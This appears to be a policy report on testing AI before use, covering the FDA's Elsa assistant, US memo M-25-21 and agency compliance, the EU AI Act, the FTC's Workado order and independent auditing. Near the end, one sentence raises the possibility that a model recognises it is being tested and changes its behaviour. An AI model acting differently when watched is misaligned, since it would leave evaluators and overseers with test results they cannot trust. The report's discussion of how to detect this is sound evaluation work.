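The FDA's own staff use a language model called Elsa, which is subject to separate government-wide rules on testing. When the FDA launched it in June 2025, the commissioner, Marty Makary, cited a "very successful pilot program" with scientific reviewers. The agency was already using Elsa to speed up scientific evaluations and reviews of trial plans, and to identify high-priority targets for inspection. The launch announcement gives no error rate, number of test cases or comparison with unaided staff.

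Some early users of Elsa found it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). In July three employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One said that anything staff didn't have time to double-check was unreliable.

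The agency's account of these errors, known as hallucinations, changed. Jeremy Walsh, then its head of AI, told an industry meeting in June that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. RAPS's *FDA* (2025) reports that he later clarified that Elsa could hallucinate like any other language model if staff used it without a document library. Even the narrower claim is too strong, because a model can cite a real document and misreport its contents. According to Futurism, the health department complained after CNN's story that the network had relied on "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version.

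A few complaints cannot show how often Elsa is wrong, and the department's reply gave no figure. The rate matters because about 6,000 employees were using Elsa each week soon after the launch. If each made ten requests and 1% of the answers contained a serious error, staff would have to catch 600 errors a week. Walsh argued that the staff are experts who recognise mistakes and that several people review the agency's work. Expert review gives some protection against an invented study, which a reviewer can look up, but less against a summary that leaves out an important side effect.

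Under the FDA's framework for companies, some of Elsa's uses would count as riskier than others. A summary of public comments has little influence on decisions about whether a drug is safe, and a reviewer can check it against the comments. Choosing factories to inspect is riskier, because a factory that Elsa wrongly ranked low might not be inspected, and nobody would discover the error. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe staff use Elsa for final decisions, but that the agency still isn't open enough about how it uses AI. Makary and Walsh had both left by then.

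### Paying for evidence about a single use

Evidence for one context of use is expensive. A company that wanted to use the same reasoning model to sort side-effect reports, read scans and predict reactions would need three sets of test cases, each with answers from qualified people. By the time the company had collected them, the supplier might have released a better model. Delay can also mean that patients get a useful drug later or that trial participants spend unnecessary nights in hospital.

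General evidence could replace some of this work. The model description, software controls and monitoring arrangements would be much the same for all three uses. Good results on similar tasks are also a reason to expect good results on a new one, and for a low-risk use, those results and a small local check might be enough. The FDA's sliding scale allows for this. The agency also has programmes through which a developer can seek approval of an AI tool for a defined purpose in drug development, so companies with the same need don't each have to repeat all the work.

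A high-risk use needs a specific test, even if the model has a good general record. Drug A's company could not learn from a model's medical exam scores how many dangerous reactions the model would miss, or whether data from hospital patients can answer a question about people at home. The company can reduce the cost of testing by giving the model less influence, if it has good evidence for whatever the decision relies on instead. Without that evidence, keeping everyone in hospital for 24 hours may be cheaper than finding 149 reactions.

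## Legal duties to test before use in the United States and the European Union

The FDA's assistant Elsa comes under rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote for the whole federal government. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, lists what agencies must do before they rely on AI for important decisions. Much of it carries over from Biden-era policy. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that OMB merged that policy's two categories of risky AI, one for rights and one for safety, and kept the duty to test before use.

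The memorandum binds federal agencies but gives the public no rights, so a claimant who lost a benefit because of an untested model could not sue under it. It does not cover state agencies, schools or private employers.

### What counts as high-impact, and what agencies must do

An AI use is *high-impact* if the output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on things such as a person's rights, safety, education, job or access to government services. OMB presumes that some uses meet this definition, including deciding benefit claims, detecting benefit fraud and screening applicants for federal jobs. An agency can override the presumption if an official explains in writing why a use doesn't meet the definition. A use can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision.

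In a federal benefits office, a model that recommends refusals for caseworkers to sign would be high-impact, but one that only finds the page with a claimant's proof of address for the caseworker to read probably would not be.

Before starting a high-impact use, the agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in the real world. If it can't access the supplier's code, model or data, it must either query the system and study the answers or give the supplier test data and get the results back. Querying is usually better because a supplier that receives the test data sees the questions, and the agency has to trust that the supplier used the same version and settings that caseworkers will use.

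The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system comments on the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The comparison with the existing process comes close to testing whether the model improves decisions, but the agency may support it with "qualitative analysis" instead of a trial. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal where appropriate.

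Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable. The officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

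### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using the AI. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the government technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

| Agency | What it said or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to development |
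| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information, and said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed |
| State | Retired one high-impact use and gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory as not high-impact |
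| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system, and had not met all the requirements for its one high-impact use |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Did not reply and had not published an update |

Some of the reclassifications may be correct. An office assistant like Copilot is not normally the principal basis for a decision about anyone, although it could become one if staff used it to judge applications. But reclassifying a system removes the duty to test it, and the agency that would have to do the testing decides whether to reclassify. Even a complete entry shows only that an agency reports having tested a system, and M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish the results.

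FedScoop found that the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it should not have needed a waiver.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the DHS border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and deleted the safeguards it had listed. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence-plate reader back to pilot status, although the tool had been in use since September 2025. ICE also retired a high-impact résumé screener that it had introduced only in January. Some changes weakened oversight, but the airport security agency upgraded one screening tool to high-impact.

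FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that DHS has since given its chief AI officer power to waive any requirement in the department's own AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so in principle they cannot override M-25-21. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, objects that the waivers have no independent review and no expiry date. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the current administration's minimal standards of openness.

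### How a résumé screener can avoid the testing duty

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, advised agencies that many uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), these uses can include screening résumés and even scoring candidates, as long as an official independently reviews the application and uses it to justify the decision. OPM had found agencies too cautious, and its *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* reports an average federal hiring time of 87 days.

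Under OPM's advice, an agency must still treat a use as high-impact if officials merely approve what the model produces. OPM also wants agencies to check samples of the output for accuracy, especially where a decision would remove someone from consideration. But Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop (*OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026) that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still escape the required safeguards.

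Meeting the conditions could also take up much of the time the model saves. If 500 people apply for a job and an official spends ten minutes on each application, the review takes about 83 hours. An official who reads only the model's top 50 can finish in about eight hours, but then the model has in effect rejected the other 450, and the agency should have tested it as a high-impact system. Staff shortages make this shortcut tempting. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

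### The EU's rules for schools and employers

The EU's AI Act applies to private companies as well as public bodies, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. In education, these are deciding admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education someone should get, and detecting cheating in exams. In employment, they include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring staff, and deciding on promotions or dismissals. The list also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits.

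A model that marks exams or ranks CVs is therefore normally covered. A tutor is covered if it assesses pupils and uses the results to steer their learning, but may not be if it only answers questions. The Act exempts a listed system that does not materially influence decisions, such as one that does only a narrow preparatory task. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, as many CV-scoring tools probably do. The European Commission issued draft guidelines on these classifications in 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

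Most of the testing duties fall on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An exam board that builds a marking system on a rented model would be a provider, as would a college that repurposes a general-purpose chatbot to decide admissions. A school that buys a finished marking system has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. It doesn't have to repeat the accuracy test on its own pupils, so it could comply with the Act without any evidence of how well the system marks their work.

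Providers must test a system before selling it, against measures and thresholds they set in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 of the Act also requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use (European Commission's *Article 15*). The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art (European Commission's *Recital 74*).

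Article 43 of the Act requires providers of education, employment and benefits systems to assess their own compliance through a procedure called internal control. The procedure does not involve a *notified body*, an outside organisation that public authorities have approved to check products (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*). The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match those documents (Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*). It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which could include replacing the underlying model.

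### Late standards and a later start

The Act does not specify how to measure accuracy. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* observes that the Act does not clearly define the term either. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and the Act presumes that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard has met the requirements that standard covers.

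Without a common method, buyers can't compare declared figures. In the résumé study by Castleman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's best score on easy pairs of candidates was higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on hard pairs, although Gemini was better on both kinds. If one supplier declared GPT-4o-mini's score on easy pairs and a competitor declared Gemini's score on hard pairs, an employer might buy the worse screener.

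These standards are late. The text agreed in May 2026 for an amendment to the Act lists their delayed preparation among the lessons from putting the Act into effect (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reports that it moved the start of the duties for education and employment systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

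The reason for the postponement is sensible, since a provider that tested now might have to retest by a different method next year. But for another sixteen months, suppliers to schools and employers will have no duty under Article 15 to declare their systems' accuracy. A buyer can still ask for the figure and write it into the contract.

### Duties on the makers of general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that make general-purpose models. Makers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for *systemic risks*, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree that their evaluations will be reproducible and have both external validity and internal validity (meaning that faults in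 the test did not produce the result).

These are good requirements for any test, but a company can meet them with, for example, a careful study of cyberattacks, without testing whether its model marks essays fairly. The school or supplier that turns the model into a marking system has to produce the evidence about marking.

| | US federal agencies, high-impact uses | EU systems for education and employment | EU's most powerful general-purpose models |
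|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The agency, sometimes through its supplier | The provider of the system | The maker of the model, and in many cases outside evaluators under the code |
| What the tests cover | The agency's intended use | The system's intended purpose | Systemic risks |
| Required outside check | None; a colleague reviews the assessment | None | The code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
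| Minimum accuracy in figures | None | None | None |
| When the duties apply | Since April 2026 for existing uses | From December 2027 | Since August 2025 |

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds shortcomings, including vagueness, in the Act's robustness rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

### Should the law set a pass mark?

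Neither M-25-21 nor the AI Act gives a percentage that a marking model or a CV screener has to reach, and there are good reasons not to set one figure for every use. If 1% of benefit claims are fraudulent, a system that flags nobody is 99% accurate but detects no fraud. The models in the OPRAISE trial matched the Cambridge examiners' degree class on only 63% of essays, but two examiners might not have agreed much more often, so a legal minimum of 80% might have ruled out the examiners too.

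A fixed figure would also become outdated quickly and give suppliers an incentive to choose easy test cases. Procedural rules are easier to revise. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, treats OMB memoranda as "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. OMB replaced its March 2024 memorandum in little more than a year without waiting for Congress, although a future administration could weaken the rules just as quickly.

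Without a pass mark, an organisation can test a system, get a poor result and use it anyway. A benefits office might find that its model overlooks one missing document in five, record this in the impact assessment, have an official accept the risk and start using the model. M-25-21 requires a plan to stop using AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but the office largely decides what is appropriate. In the EU, the provider chooses the threshold its own product must pass, although the authorities can challenge that choice later.

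Lawmakers could require more without setting one pass mark for every organisation. They could require each organisation to publish its own pass mark before testing, and to show that the system makes serious errors no more often than the process it replaces. The FDA's draft framework already has drug companies plan their tests in advance. Agencies that have never measured their own staff's error rate would find the comparison hard, but they also have little basis for claiming that a model is an improvement.

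### The Workado order

In the United States, a company that advertises an accuracy figure without evidence for it can face legal action, even if no law required it to test. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power over deceptive advertising against Workado, which had advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, the software was 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing.

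The two figures may describe different tasks. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing. According to the FTC's notice of the settlement (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy "across all types of text" from generative AI programs. Even a true figure for academic papers would not have supported that claim. The 53% figure also doesn't show how well the detector would do on pupils' essays, and the FTC's announcement gives no figure for academic writing.

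The gap would matter a great deal to a school. If pupils used AI to write 50 of 1,000 essays, a detector that was 98% accurate on both AI-written and pupil-written essays would catch 49 of the 50 and wrongly flag 19 honest pupils. At 53% accuracy, it would catch about half of the 50 and wrongly flag about 447 honest pupils.

Under the final order, Workado may not make claims about how well its AI detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for those claims when it makes them (FTC). It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The commissioners approved the order 3–0.

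The order binds only Workado, though the law behind it applies to other advertisers. What counts as competent and reliable evidence for AI is still unsettled, but Crowell & Moring expects it to involve information about both training and testing (*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims*, 2025). This kind of enforcement also comes after people have bought the product, and it gives cautious suppliers a reason to publish no figures. A rule like Article 15 instead requires suppliers to declare a figure, which others can then check.

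### Who should do the testing

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Much of this debate is about catastrophic risks, as the headline suggests, but the same questions arise when an outsider tests a marking model or a CV screener.

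An auditor that the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Even if every auditor is honest, a supplier can hire several and publish only the best report, much as companies tested several model variants on Chatbot Arena and published only the best score. If each of five auditors has an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad system, the chance that at least one passes it is 67%. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor or by making suppliers register every audit before it starts.

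Government watchdogs are more independent, but they often examine records instead of running the model. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that the US Treasury's inspector general for tax found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracks data-quality checks for its high-impact models. The finding is useful for judging the agency's management, but it does not show how often the models are wrong about taxpayers.

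To measure how many missing documents a model overlooks, outside evaluators also need access to the exact version, prompts and settings that the benefits office uses, as well as realistic files and permission to publish what they find. They don't need access to the model's internal workings for this, but they may need it, or at least the model's chains of thought, to investigate whether the model recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

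Leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make sure that the results are useful. Access alone does not guarantee this. Apple's researchers had all the access they needed and still scored models on puzzles with no solution. An evaluator with full access to a CV screener could make a similar mistake by treating past hiring decisions as the correct answers.

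Competence is the hardest of these requirements to meet, because an evaluator of a marking model has to understand statistics, language models and the subject of the exam. Many people who understand all three will have worked for an exam board or an AI company, so strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool. An exam board could instead use a team, with examiners from another board to mark the scripts and a statistician to design the test. It should publish the design before the team sees any results, so that outsiders can point out a bad answer key in time to replace it.
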